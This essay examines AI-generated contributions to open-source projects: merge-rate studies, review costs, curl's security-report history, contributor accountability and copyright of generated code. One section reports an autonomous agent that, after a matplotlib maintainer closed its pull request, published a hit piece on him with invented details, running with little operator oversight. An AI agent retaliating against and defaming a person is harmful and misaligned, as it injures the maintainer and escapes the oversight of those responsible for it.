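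Flagged pull requests were rare until the autumn of 2025. Contributors opened 13 that September and 50 in October. The count was lower in November and December, then rose to 62 in January 2026 and peaked at 342 in May. It stayed near that level in June (327) and July (335).

The 1,786 went to 76 of the 10,000 projects, and most of those 76 had fewer than five. Two projects accounted for about 42% of the total. Hugging Face's library for AI models, transformers, had 454, and click, a Python package for command-line programs, had 291. Raskin and colleagues think that popularity and labelling habits largely determine which projects appear. They also suggest that the problem may be less severe across open source as a whole than it looks to the affected maintainers, though they consider those maintainers' sense of being overwhelmed well founded.

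Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 flagged requests, or 0.6%. In the illustration above, a maintainer who spent a full 30 minutes reviewing each one would save about 45 seconds per review. Few seem to have got a full review, since half of the unmerged requests were closed within about six and a half hours and the typical one had a single comment. The typical flagged request was not especially big, with one commit, two files touched and 37 lines changed. The older study found the same medians for commits and files.

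When maintainers gave reasons, many were ones that a reviewer of human work would recognise. Seventy-six requests duplicated another that was still open, 67 came without adequate evidence of testing, 64 didn't fix the underlying problem, and 42 failed to build. Maintainers called 92 changes pointless and couldn't make sense of 122. Another 141 broke the project's rules on AI. In 117 cases the maintainer said only that the request looked AI-generated, but in just nine did one object to AI code on principle. In 439 cases maintainers gave no reason, and 339 of these were in transformers and click. (The paper's abstract describes most of the requests as closed without a reason, but by its own count this was about a quarter.)

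Quick rejection is reasonable because it saves maintainers time. If a maintainer can recognise a hopeless request in five minutes, and spends the full 30 only on those she will merge, the break-even merge rate drops from 25% to about 5%. But quick rejection hurts contributors whose good work looks generated, because five minutes may be too short to tell the difference. Only 4.1% of the authors protested, some saying they had used no AI, but a newcomer who gets a slop label and no explanation may leave without protesting.

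The 0.6% merge rate covers only pull requests that a maintainer had called slop, which maintainers seldom merge. It doesn't measure how often AI-assisted pull requests in general are merged. If the developer who found the missing day in the date filter had sent in her corrected version, nobody would have had a reason to call it slop, and the search would have missed it. The search would also have missed bad requests that a maintainer closed without using one of the search terms, so Raskin and colleagues treat their count as a lower bound on slop.

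Projects accept a growing amount of AI-assisted work. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 repositories behind the most widely used software packages. The share of their commits that declared AI use rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. These commits were accepted, but maintainers themselves may have written many of them. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examines 33,707 pull requests by coding agents, 28.3% of which merged instantly. An instant merge may well mean that the person who prompted the agent also had the right to merge. Other pull requests needed several rounds of revision, and their senders often disappeared once a reviewer gave feedback that called for judgement. None of these figures is the merge rate for AI-assisted changes from strangers, which the break-even calculation requires.

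### Strangers' chances in 2025

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) counted every pull request, whether or not anyone had complained about it. A DDoS, or distributed denial-of-service attack, floods a server with so many requests that it can't serve its real users. The paper applies the term to maintainers who have more submissions than they can read.

The researchers chose 294 active repositories, each with at least 5,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), and collected 1.2 million pull requests from January 2023 to December 2025, excluding obvious bot accounts. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly pattern of 2023 and 2024, projected it into 2025, and compared the projection with what happened.

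Pull requests ran 6.8% above the projection, or about 27,000 extra over the year, while the share that projects merged was only 1% lower than expected. The merge rate fell much more for one-time contributors, people who had sent a repository exactly one pull request or issue. Their rate was 18.18% below the projection in relative terms, or about nine percentage points. This implies that projects merged roughly 40% of these requests, when the earlier pattern would have led to nearly 50%. At 40%, a 30-minute review that might save 120 minutes is still worth doing, so by the end of 2025 reviewing these requests was less worthwhile on average than before but still worth the time, at least in these projects and on those illustrative numbers.

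An increase of 6.8% also seems modest for something the title likens to an attack. Kibana, Elastic's data tool, went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025. That is over 9,000 more in a year, equal to about a third of the estimated excess, and some of the increase may come from Elastic's own staff working faster.

Afroz and colleagues also can't attribute the change to AI, because they didn't observe who used it, and anything else that changed in 2025 would look the same in their data. They checked their method by pretending that the break had come in January 2024. The model correctly found no effect on pull requests at that false date, but it did find one on issues, so the results for issues are less reliable. The number of issues also fell in 2025, contrary to what the researchers expected. The data end just before the steep growth that Raskin and colleagues recorded, so the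 figures for 2026 may be worse.

### What the senders get out of it

Some senders want money. Bug bounties pay for each genuine security flaw reported, and senders lose nothing if a report is false, so they have an incentive to send as many as possible. *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, by a maintainer of more than 300 projects, describes people hoping to get quick payouts by running many AI agents.

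Others want a record of activity. Each GitHub profile has a contribution graph, a calendar with a coloured square for every day on which the user did something public. Opening a pull request colours a square whether or not anyone merges it. Practitioners told Afroz and colleagues, or wrote in discussions the researchers analysed, that people farm such contributions for their CVs because the job market is bad. One warned that people might also build up a convincing profile to slip malicious code into a project later.

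It is hard to know how many senders think this way. The 1,786 flagged requests came from 1,074 people, most of whom sent only one, though one person sent 52. Someone set on filling a contribution graph would presumably send more than one, but the study would have missed any that went to other projects or that nobody labelled. Raskin and colleagues say the motives are unclear and might include curiosity about what an agent can do, or a sincere wish to help. Stenberg had the impression that many of the people who sent him false security reports in 2025 believed they were being useful.

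Open-source projects had many one-off contributors long before coding agents. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of popular GitHub projects in which casual contributors made up 49% of all contributors and wrote 1.73% of the commits. When a project has always had hundreds of people each sending one small contribution, its maintainers will notice if a few more people try or if each person sends two or three, even if few of them behave badly.

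### Review time as a commons

*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) compares reviewers' time to the shared pasture in Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay on the tragedy of the commons. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it, while everyone who uses the pasture shares the damage from overgrazing. Each herder therefore keeps adding cows until the grass is gone. Similarly, a contributor who sends an unchecked patch gets any credit it brings, but checking it uses reviewers' time that everyone else's patches also need.

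Baltes and colleagues borrow a definition of slop with three properties: it looks competent on the surface, takes much less effort to make than the same thing would without AI, and can be produced in bulk. Together, these properties make it effective at using up reviewers' time. Their evidence comes from their earlier study, *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), which analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News. One team reported 30 pull requests a day among six reviewers. At half an hour each, that would take two and a half hours of every reviewer's day. People who post about AI slop are not a random sample of developers, so the posts illustrate the complaint but are weak evidence of how common it is.

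Baltes and colleagues argue that better generated code would not necessarily solve the problem. Good code is quicker to review, but as long as a human has to check any part of each contribution, total review time grows with the number of contributions, and generating them takes little effort. If the average review fell from 30 minutes to 15 while the number of pull requests tripled, maintainers would spend 50% more time on review than they do now.

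Maintainers are also cautious about using AI to review contributions. A tool that reviews generated code may make the same mistakes as the tool that wrote it, and somebody has to verify its comments, which can take longer than reviewing the change unaided. Maintainers prefer to use AI for jobs whose results a person can check quickly, such as grouping duplicate reports.

The comparison with a pasture is imperfect in two ways. Hardin's herders could not keep one another out, whereas a project can stop accepting outside changes at any time, and some have. Cows also only use up the pasture, while a good contributor saves maintainers work and may become a reviewer, which would add to the shared resource. Baltes and colleagues partly accept the first point, since they rely on Elinor Ostrom's research into communities that kept shared resources going by making and enforcing their own rules. The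 second point suggests that the outcome depends on how many contributors check their work and stay.

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries and found that few treated AI authorship alone as grounds for rejection. Their willingness to review a contribution depended on whether it was limited in scope, explained its reasons, included evidence of testing, and had a responsive human behind it. The researchers distinguish correct changes from reviewable ones, since a correct change can still take a long time to assess if the contributor hasn't explained why it is needed or how it was tested.

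### curl after the slop stopped

curl is the best test of what happens when quality improves. It has perhaps thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. Most of its trouble has been with security reports. A maintainer can close a pull request for an unwanted feature without reading it, but someone has to look at every security report because any of them might describe a real vulnerability.

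From April 2019, curl paid for genuine vulnerability reports through HackerOne, a website that handles them for many organisations. Before the bounty closed, it paid out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, as Stenberg wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. It was a success for years, but then people began to submit whatever a chatbot told them.

In May 2025 Stenberg began requiring reporters to say whether they had used AI. *OSS Is Going Just Great*, a timeline of trouble in open source, records that in the same month he started banning without warning anyone who sent slop. He also published a list of the slop reports.

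By July, Stenberg had concluded that none of this was working. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) explained that a banned reporter could open a new account the following week, and that HackerOne's reputation scores worried only people who already had a reputation. About 20% of the year's reports were AI slop, and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person security team for half an hour to three hours each. That is at least an hour and a half of work per report, or 30 hours per real vulnerability. Some of his colleagues had only about three hours a week for curl. He considered charging a fee that honest reporters would get back, but thought it hostile for an open project, and the team had no way of handling the money.

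Skilled people were already getting much better results with AI. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, reported that the team had finished reviewing 809 possible problems from two AI analysis tools and had fixed the 15% or so that were real.

curl ended its bounty for security reports on 31 January 2026 and moved reporting to GitHub at the same time. The number of reports then fell. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) couldn't say whether the reason was the missing money, the move, or that the "sloptimists" hadn't yet found the new address. GitHub suited the job badly because the team couldn't discuss a report privately among themselves or publish the invalid ones, and on 1 March curl returned to HackerOne without the bounty.

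The reports got better, whereas the slop should have come back if it had depended on where reports were sent. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem. The share of reports that turned out to be vulnerabilities was back at 15–16%, at or above its 2024 level, and many more of the rest described ordinary bugs. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was itself more than double that of earlier years, and almost all of them involved AI. In an informal social media poll, maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him that they saw the same trend.

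With twice as many reports, each three times as likely to be right, the curl team has about six times as many real vulnerabilities to deal with. A false report takes only the time needed to recognize that it's false. For a true one, the team has to judge how serious the bug is, write a fix, work out when the bug first appeared, write a public advisory, and correspond with the person who found it. The break-even calculation fits true reports badly because they give the maintainer more work instead of saving her time, while the benefit goes to curl's users.

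Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* in late May that security reports were coming in at more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Halfway through the release cycle, twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for publication, a record for the project. He was already working 50-hour weeks, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. In *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*, Stenberg apologised to contributors because security reports had kept him from merging more of their pending pull requests.

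The team then accepted no security reports in July, a break that Stenberg (2026) announced as a holiday in *curl summer of bliss*. Ordinary issues and pull requests stayed open. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) said the maintainers had felt relief within days and gone back to reviewing queued pull requests and neglected parts of the code. They feared a surge of reports when they reopened on 3 August. *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026* counts seven reports in the first week, one of them a confirmed low-severity vulnerability.

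The respite was short, and by late October the team was getting about ten reports a day over a weekend and the days after it. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) answered people who told him to throw out anything that AI had touched. He wrote that made-up reports had practically vanished since the spring, that all of the hundreds of reports from recent months had involved AI, and that ignoring them would leave real vulnerabilities open. His remaining complaint was that even a minor bug now came with hundreds of lines of repetitive explanation. Baltes and colleagues call that verbosity slop because it adds to the reviewer's work without helping, but Stenberg doesn't, because the reports are accurate.

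Pull requests had started to follow the same path. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* noted a steep rise over the previous month in changes made with AI help. He had no objection to good ones, but the quality was uneven, and many people pasted in long generated explanations, he suspected because they didn't understand their own change. curl responded by limiting every contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI. The effort of writing code used to limit how many changes people sent, and the rule restores some of that limit. Contributors will want to use their two places for their best work, and they can't send a third change until the project has dealt with one of the others.

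In the same message he announced that the team would handle low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public so that volunteers could help. The team needed that help in early November. curl had signed up for a scanning service that Anthropic offers to important open-source projects, and the first scan reported 45 vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team classified five as vulnerabilities, 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report mistook safe code for a vulnerability, and its suggested patch would have created the hole it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports identified real problems, which is an excellent rate. Some came with a nearly perfect patch, but more often a person had to work through the long report and write the fix. Two weeks later eleven of the bugs were still unfixed, and no user had ever run into any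 of the problems.

Easier contributing also has considerable benefits. According to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*, curl had by then merged code from more than 200 people that year, well above the total for any previous year. Fourteen people had at least ten commits each, and five of them were newcomers. Returning contributors like these make a long first review worthwhile, and Stenberg said that many of the newcomers were getting at least some help from AI tools.

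He also said that he was spending more time than usual reviewing and commenting on other people's changes. The team still reviews every contribution by hand, with AI review tools as a supplement. On 5 December, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026* confirmed a record number of first-time authors and called the wave of helpers great. A release was due the following Wednesday, and 19 vulnerabilities were waiting for publication. Another 25 findings had arrived from Anthropic's scanner that week, and the team had put off looking at any of them until after the release.

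## Who answers for a change that its sender does not understand?

A security report can be useful to curl even if its sender can't explain it, because the team reproduces the bug and writes the fix. With a pull request, the project keeps the sender's code. Somebody then has to explain why it was written that way, repair it when it breaks, and take the blame if it does harm. Both sides of the dispute call all of this "accountability", and it isn't always clear which part they mean.

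Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, imagines a developer who asks an LLM for a feature. The generated code contains a division by zero, and the developer approves it after a careless look at the diff. The program later fails at that line while a student is enrolling. Camargo argues that reviewing the line didn't change who produced it. The developer can truthfully say that she didn't write it, but that doesn't help the student. Camargo would also examine the release process, the software that runs the model and the organisation that operates the service.

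### Explaining, repairing and taking the blame

Contributors explain their changes during review. If a maintainer asks why a date filter stops at midnight, a contributor who has read the code can give the reason or admit a mistake. One who hasn't read it can guess or pass the question to the model, which will produce a plausible-sounding reason whether or not there was one.

In 2025, LLVM, a large compiler project, required contributors to understand AI-generated code before submitting it. *Our AI policy vs code of conduct and vs reality*, a thread on its forum, quotes a newcomer who was using AI to contribute anyway. The newcomer called the code terrible and had received more than 100 comments on the latest pull request. Because the project's code of conduct also calls for patience with newcomers, reviewers had kept explaining the code to the person who sent it.

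A contributor can still be useful without understanding everything. The guide for Apache DataFusion, a query engine, suggests that contributors point out the parts they are unsure of, which tells the reviewer where to look. One example is a function call that seems to work but might fail if two copies run at once.

A merged change can need repairs for years. In *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, a discussion on the forum of the software company Modular, one contributor lists ten pull requests that followed from a change to how the standard library computes hashes (short numbers that stand in for longer data). One moved an old hashing method into its own file, and a later one deleted the method. In February 2026 the contributor opened another issue to discuss further improvements.

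A contributor who never read her own change is no better placed to repair it when it breaks than a stranger with a coding agent. This is a loss, but it's easy to exaggerate, because most one-off contributors had moved on long before anyone needed them, even when they wrote every line by hand. A maintainer with a good agent can also repair unfamiliar code much faster now than a few years ago.

Someone who submits code without reading it seems more to blame for an error than someone who read the code and missed it. But blame does little good unless the person blamed has something to lose. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), a survey on the future of code review, observes that people can delegate some judgments to tools, but the tools can't bear responsibility. A contributor with a month-old account and no plans to return can't bear much either. The sign-off at least attaches a name to the change,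 whatever its legal weight.

*To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), a study of projects' AI policies, uses "accountability" to mean understanding a change, explaining it in review and staying responsible for its upkeep. It explicitly excludes blame. That emphasis seems right for volunteers, because they need answers every day and rarely have a use for blame.

Reviewers say they notice when nobody can answer for a change. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses the same survey of practitioners as *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and compares their answers to matched questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Unclear ownership was a common reason to pause a review for 29.3% of them when an AI had written the change, and for 14.6% when a person had. If part of a change remained uncertain and they had no time to check it, 43.9% would block an AI-written change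 and 19.4% a human-written one. Asked what usually satisfies them that they have checked enough, 55.2% chose their own reasoning through the critical cases for AI-written changes, against 28.5% for human-written ones. These are self-reported habits, and reviewers may behave differently when many requests are waiting. Still, the answers are consistent with each other, since a reviewer who can't rely on the author to have thought through the hard cases has to do it herself.

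### Replies within minutes

Andrew Lamb helps maintain DataFusion and two related projects, and has reviewed code for more than 20 years. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), he writes that when he comments on a stranger's change, he now often gets a reply within minutes, in what looks like unedited AI text. He learns little from these exchanges and doubts that the contributors learn more than he does. Some people sent more than ten pull requests in one day, so the project began to limit how many each person may have open.

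He calls such a contributor a "meat proxy". Willison (2026) credits the phrase to Niklas Gruhn, who used it in August for people who pass AI output to their colleagues without reading it. Gruhn didn't object to asking an AI, but he advised reading and checking the answer and then writing a reply in your own words, because that is decent evidence that you read it. Frank Allenby had already described dealing with such people in *Meat-based LLM proxies*, where he wrote that you can't reason with the person because the person isn't doing the reasoning.

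Lamb's main objection is that if the sender only carries messages between a maintainer and a model, the maintainer could talk to the model himself. He would choose the model, give it the project's conventions, watch the tests run and interrupt when it went wrong, all without waiting for someone to copy his comments across. DataFusion's guide adds that review is meant both to finish the task and to share knowledge between author and reviewer, and that a change its sender doesn't understand does neither.

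I find this hard to answer where the sender has nothing to add.

 

But some senders have something to add. Suppose the person who wants the date filter has ten years of expenses in the app and found that the filter took eight seconds to load them. Neither the maintainer nor the model had that information. Under his plan, Lamb will now give priority to pull requests from people who use the software, because they can tell whether their agent's output is any good and have a reason to keep working on it. After them he favours earlier contributors, changes that other contributors have already approved, and people whose GitHub accounts are more than a year old.

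He used to put newcomers first because the projects needed people to write code. Now he often takes weeks to reply to long-standing contributors, which he blames partly on his habit of starting too many things at once. He concedes that newcomers need a record to get attention and attention to build a record, but trusts that motivated ones will manage.

The age of an account is a poor guide to whether its owner understands a change. Rahman and colleagues found that practitioners gave more weight to how a newcomer takes part in the current review than to the reputation on their profile. This is fairer, but participation has become harder to judge. A prompt reply used to be a good sign, but one that arrives three minutes after a difficult question may now be a bad sign, because AI could have written it.

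### SwiftTerm

Miguel de Icaza has had a better experience maintaining SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old library for building terminal emulators (the windows in which people type commands). In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he gets involve AI in some way.

He used to look through other people's copies of his project to see what they were struggling with, and at first he found vibe-coded patches that hid the symptoms of deeper bugs. In one copy an agent had apparently tried to fix every open issue, and none of the fixes was worth merging. Over the past year, he writes, AI fixes have gone from wrong to roughly right, though the first version still often needs work. He now gets detailed patches instead of bug reports that he might look at if he had a free evening. He is grateful for the patches and treats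 each one as evidence that a user hit a real problem and cared enough to send something.

He also meets Lamb's proxies, whom he calls "Promptsplainers". They paste his objections into a chatbot and paste back whatever comes out, and he says that even an occasional one can enrage a maintainer. But he thinks he can still coach the human at the other end.

One maintainer has Claude and ChatGPT review a patch before he reads it line by line. They regularly find design faults and side effects that would take him hours to trace. He pays for this himself because not every contributor has access to the best models. He then sends the contributor specific corrections. If the contributor of an important fix has stopped responding, he cleans up the patch and merges it.

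Each account is one maintainer's impressions, and neither gives a merge rate. They also disagree less than their tone suggests. De Icaza's typical contributor is a user with a problem, the kind of person at the top of Lamb's list. Lamb complains about people who send a lot of code and say little about what problem it solves. De Icaza acknowledges that his way of working would be hard to extend to projects whose few core maintainers are already overstretched.

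De Icaza's account even supports part of Lamb's objection. When a contributor disappears, de Icaza explains and repairs the code himself, using models that he chose and paid for. He needed only the problem and a first draft from the sender. He knows the code well enough to do this, and he is willing. A maintainer who lacks that knowledge or willingness might prefer a clear bug report with steps to reproduce the problem, which is what DataFusion's guide recommends to people who would otherwise send unread code. De Icaza would reply that he got bug reports for years and seldom had time to act on them. He can now hand a report to an agent, though, so reports are as useful to him as ever, and the draft is probably less useful now than he suggests.

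### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an autonomous agent opened a pull request on matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, found tasks and submitted work without a person checking each step. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers to give an AI model a personality and let it act online.

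In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Scott Shambaugh describes a pull request that an AI agent sent to Matplotlib, which he helps maintain as a volunteer. The agent replaced one function with a faster equivalent in three places. According to *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a post on the agent's own site, this cut the time of an operation from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh closed the request because Matplotlib required a human who could show that they understood any new code.

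The agent then published a long post about Shambaugh by name. It had searched his record of contributions and used what it found, along with some invented details, to argue that he was a hypocrite. It attributed his decision to insecurity and prejudice against AI. The agent later apologised and kept sending changes to other projects. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its post.

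Shambaugh had replied on the pull request that whoever deployed an agent is responsible for its conduct. He doubted this would help, because nobody could find out whose computer the agent was running on.

The operator eventually came forward anonymously. A later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh's website, quotes their statement. They had set the agent up as a "social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and told it to keep a blog. When it reported a comment on its work, they usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". They said they hadn't ordered the attack or read it before it went up. When the agent reported the hostile reaction, they told it to act more professionally, and left it running for six days after the attack. The file that defined its personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to stand down when it was right.

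Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human posed as an agent. Which explanation is true affects how badly the operator behaved, but hardly affects who was responsible. Even if the operator didn't order the attack, they had given the agent a combative character (or let it edit its own), a place to publish and an instruction not to ask. The companies whose models the agent used are harder to blame, because the operator switched between several providers and none of them could see everything the agent was doing.

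It was fairly clear who should answer for the agent, but without a name nobody could do much about it. The agent had produced plenty of explanation, but its GitHub account went quiet after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, so a project that had merged its code would have had no author to go back to. Under matplotlib's *Community management guide*, moderators can ban an agent immediately but should file conduct reports about human users. That makes sense, since a conduct process is meant for someone who can care about the outcome.

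Shambaugh's case also led to an error that someone did answer for. Ars Technica's article about it included quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to him. The error resembled a vibe coder's because nobody had checked the AI's output, but this time there was a publisher to complain to. Ars Technica took the article down and admitted what had happened.

### Should maintainers judge the code alone?

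The agent's post argued that projects should evaluate code on its merits, whoever or whatever sends it. Many people who dislike the post agree with this, and they have a good case. Identical diffs behave identically, and an author's explanation can't correct a faulty one. Judging code by its origin can also lose a project useful fixes. De Icaza offered the game engine Godot a small bug fix that his team had already used in production, and the project rejected it because he disclosed his use of AI. His team has 60 to 80 such improvements, which it now tends to keep to itself.

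Even the matplotlib case gives the argument some support, because the maintainers could have turned the change down without knowing who sent it. Shambaugh writes that, after further discussion, they decided the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth having.

Testing can show that a program builds, gives the right answers for the tested inputs, and runs at a certain speed on a particular machine. A careful reader or a good review tool can also find mistakes, clumsy structure and security holes without the author's help. This checking will probably get easier as the tools improve.

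But people judge code less well than the argument assumes. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision, labelled as written by a human or an AI. The label had no detectable effect, but the developers accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was more complex. In a smaller laboratory study, also cited, 28 participants inspected and repaired code differently when they knew that an LLM had written it, and did better on some measures. So knowing where code came from can help people judge it.

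Knowing the author can also help a reviewer. For example, a maintainer who knows that a contributor always gets dates wrong will check the dates. According to *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), reviewers can learn a colleague's strengths and weaknesses, but a model's are uneven and vary from one attempt to the next.

The most obvious thing missing from a diff is the sender's intent. If the filter leaves out 31 March, the code shows this and a test can confirm it, but neither shows whether the sender wanted it. She may have been matching a bank's statements, which close at midnight, in which case the maintainer's "fix" would remove the behaviour she needed. A sender who has used the filter can settle this in a sentence, even if she can't read Python.

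Design choices are harder to answer for, because the sender may not know the relevant facts or be able to find them in the code. Willison (2026) describes a change that the makers of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, made to their own copy of the compiler for the programming language Zig. It made compiling Bun four times faster. They didn't offer it to Zig, which refuses LLM-authored contributions, but one of Zig's core contributors explained that the project wouldn't have accepted it anyway, because the technique has consequences for the language itself. The speed test measured the gain correctly but couldn't have revealed this problem. A contributor who talks to the project before starting would learn about it, whether or not she uses AI.

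The code also doesn't show whether the sender will come back. Cro (2026), who works for the foundation behind Zig, argues in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* that a project bets on the person and not on the first pull request. The project benefits later, from contributors who learn the codebase, maintain their changes for a while after they are merged, and help decide what to do when a problem turns up. Cro accepts that someone could use an LLM and be a good contributor, but thinks it irrational to bet on such people when there are plenty of others without that risk.

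That is a reasonable way to allocate scarce attention, but many of the helpful newcomers who recently came to curl had some help from AI, which is evidence against treating AI users as bad bets. Zig's own experience suggests that asking contributors follow-up questions is a better test. The project received pull requests that looked fine from people who said they had used no LLM, and a few questions showed that they were relaying a model's mistaken answers.

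Matplotlib had another reason to refuse the change, unrelated to the quality of the code. Shambaugh had found the speed-up himself, measured it and written up the solution as an exercise for beginners, which took him longer than making the change would have. He wanted somebody to learn how to contribute. Even if the agent's three edits were perfect, merging them would have taken that exercise away from beginners.

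This matters more when the change is large. With a three-line fix to a visible bug, a maintainer who knows the code can work out the reasons for herself and take over the upkeep, so it matters little to her if the author can't answer questions. But Zig has received 10,000-line pull requests from first-time contributors. If the sender can't explain a change of that size, a maintainer would have to study it for days before anyone could explain it.

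## What legal risk does generated code carry for a project?

Models learn to program from other people's code, so a generated contribution may include code whose copyright belongs to someone else. A maintainer could spend days learning how a 10,000-line change works without finding out whether someone else owns part of it. The contributor wouldn't know either, even if she had read every line.

Projects worry about copying and about ownership. A model may reproduce code from its training data whose licence the project can't accept, in which case the contributor had no right to submit it. The output may also not have the human author that copyright law requires, in which case nobody owns it and the project can't enforce a copyleft licence on it. A single generated function can raise both problems, because it can infringe someone else's copyright even if the contributor holds no copyright in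 it.

### How often models copy

Copyright covers how a programmer expressed something, not what the code does, so two people who independently write the same obvious loop aren't infringing on each other. The risk arises when a model outputs a long or distinctive passage from its training data, usually without the notice that named the author and the licence. If the passage came from a GPL project and ends up in an app under the MIT licence, the app's maintainers are distributing it on terms that its owner never agreed to.

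In 2021, when Copilot was new, GitHub measured how often it recited code from its training data. A GitHub researcher reviewed about 450,000 suggestions made to GitHub employees and found 41 real cases of recitation, or about one per user every ten weeks. All the recited passages appeared in at least ten different files, and most in more than a hundred. Copilot recited most when it had little context, and it once suggested the text of the GPL in an empty file. GitHub had an interest in a low number, but the pattern is believable because models are most likely to memorize text that appears often in their training data.

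LiCoEval, a 2024 benchmark, tested 14 models and found that even the best wrote code strikingly similar to an existing open-source implementation in 0.88% to 2.01% of cases. Most of the models couldn't name the right licence, especially for copyleft code. The prompts came from existing functions, which made the models more likely to reproduce memorised code than in ordinary work, and these models are now old. Newer agents usually work with the whole project in context, which should make them reproduce less memorised code, but they also write far more code.

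The legal risk grows with the amount of generated code. If 1% of generated functions were close copies of existing code, which is a pessimistic assumption, a patch with three functions would have about a 3% chance of containing one, and a patch with fifty would have about a 40% chance. A close copy needn't infringe, because the function may be too short or too conventional for copyright to protect. Still, the higher risk in larger patches is some justification for the size limits that GCC and QEMU have chosen.

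### The Copilot lawsuit and other rulings on copying

In 2022 a group of programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over Copilot. They had published code under licences that require anyone who copies it to keep the author's name and notice, and they gave examples of Copilot reproducing their code "essentially verbatim" without either. On 16 September 2026 a US appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, rejected one of their main claims.

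The claim relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids removing or altering copyright information such as an author's name. Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, reasoned for the court that Copilot produces new works that never carried this information, rather than removing it from existing copies. Similarly, someone who recites a poem from memory without naming the poet may be infringing the poet's copyright, but she hasn't removed the poet's name from a copy.

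The ruling leaves undecided whether a near-verbatim output infringes copyright, which is what a project most needs to know. The programmers have no ordinary claim of copyright infringement in the case, and their two claims for breach of contract were not part of the appeal. They also argued that the companies were liable for what they did with the code on its way into the models, but the court refused to consider this because they had raised it too late. Even the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that filed a brief on the defendants' side and announced in the title of its account that the court had saved AI training, concedes in *Doe v. Github* (2026) that the decision is no blanket defence and that close similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that somebody removed a notice.

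Courts elsewhere have come closer to that question, though not with code. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (Sookman, 2025) describes a publisher's case in which a federal judge in New York allowed claims against OpenAI over infringing output to proceed. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. It held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, that this was itself a form of copying, and that OpenAI was responsible for the lyrics its models produced in response to simple prompts. A week earlier, in a case about an image generator, the High Court in London held that a model that doesn't store its training pictures is not an infringing copy of them.

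These defendants all build or sell AI. A project that merges a copied passage is in a different legal position because it distributes the passage itself. Under US law, someone can infringe copyright without knowing it, so "the model wrote it" would not be a defence, although a court can reduce the damages if the mistake was innocent.

### Code without an author

American law is clearer about ownership. The Copyright Office refused to register a picture that Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, said a machine had made on its own. A federal appeals court agreed, and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The appeals court held that the law requires a human to have authored the work "in the first instance" (quoted in Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider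 Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*, 2026).

Hicks Johnson's *The Supreme Court Declines to Answer AI's Authorship Question* points out that the Court's refusal to hear Thaler's case was not a ruling on its merits. Thaler had also sought copyright for a work with no human contribution. Someone who prompts an agent for an afternoon has contributed something, but it is unclear whether that is enough for copyright.

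In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone, with the technology then available, don't give a person enough control over AI output to be its author. A prompt conveys an idea, and the system determines how that idea is expressed. The Office compared repeated prompting to re-rolling dice and said it doesn't change this. A person does hold copyright in work she wrote herself that can still be seen in the output, in her creative changes to the output, and in her creative selection and arrangement of the material. The report is an agency's interpretation and doesn't bind the courts.

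The dice comparison fits Karpathy's loop well. A vibe coder who asks for random changes until a bug disappears has chosen among outputs without shaping any of them. A developer who rewrites the part of the date filter that handles 31 March owns the copyright in at least her rewrite, unless it is just the one obvious way to write that code. The claim to copyright is therefore weakest for vibe coding in the strict sense.

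Copyleft depends on copyright because it gives people permission to copy code only under certain conditions. If a piece of code has no copyright, people can copy it without permission and ignore those conditions. A company could take an uncopyrighted module from a GPL project and put it in a closed-source product.

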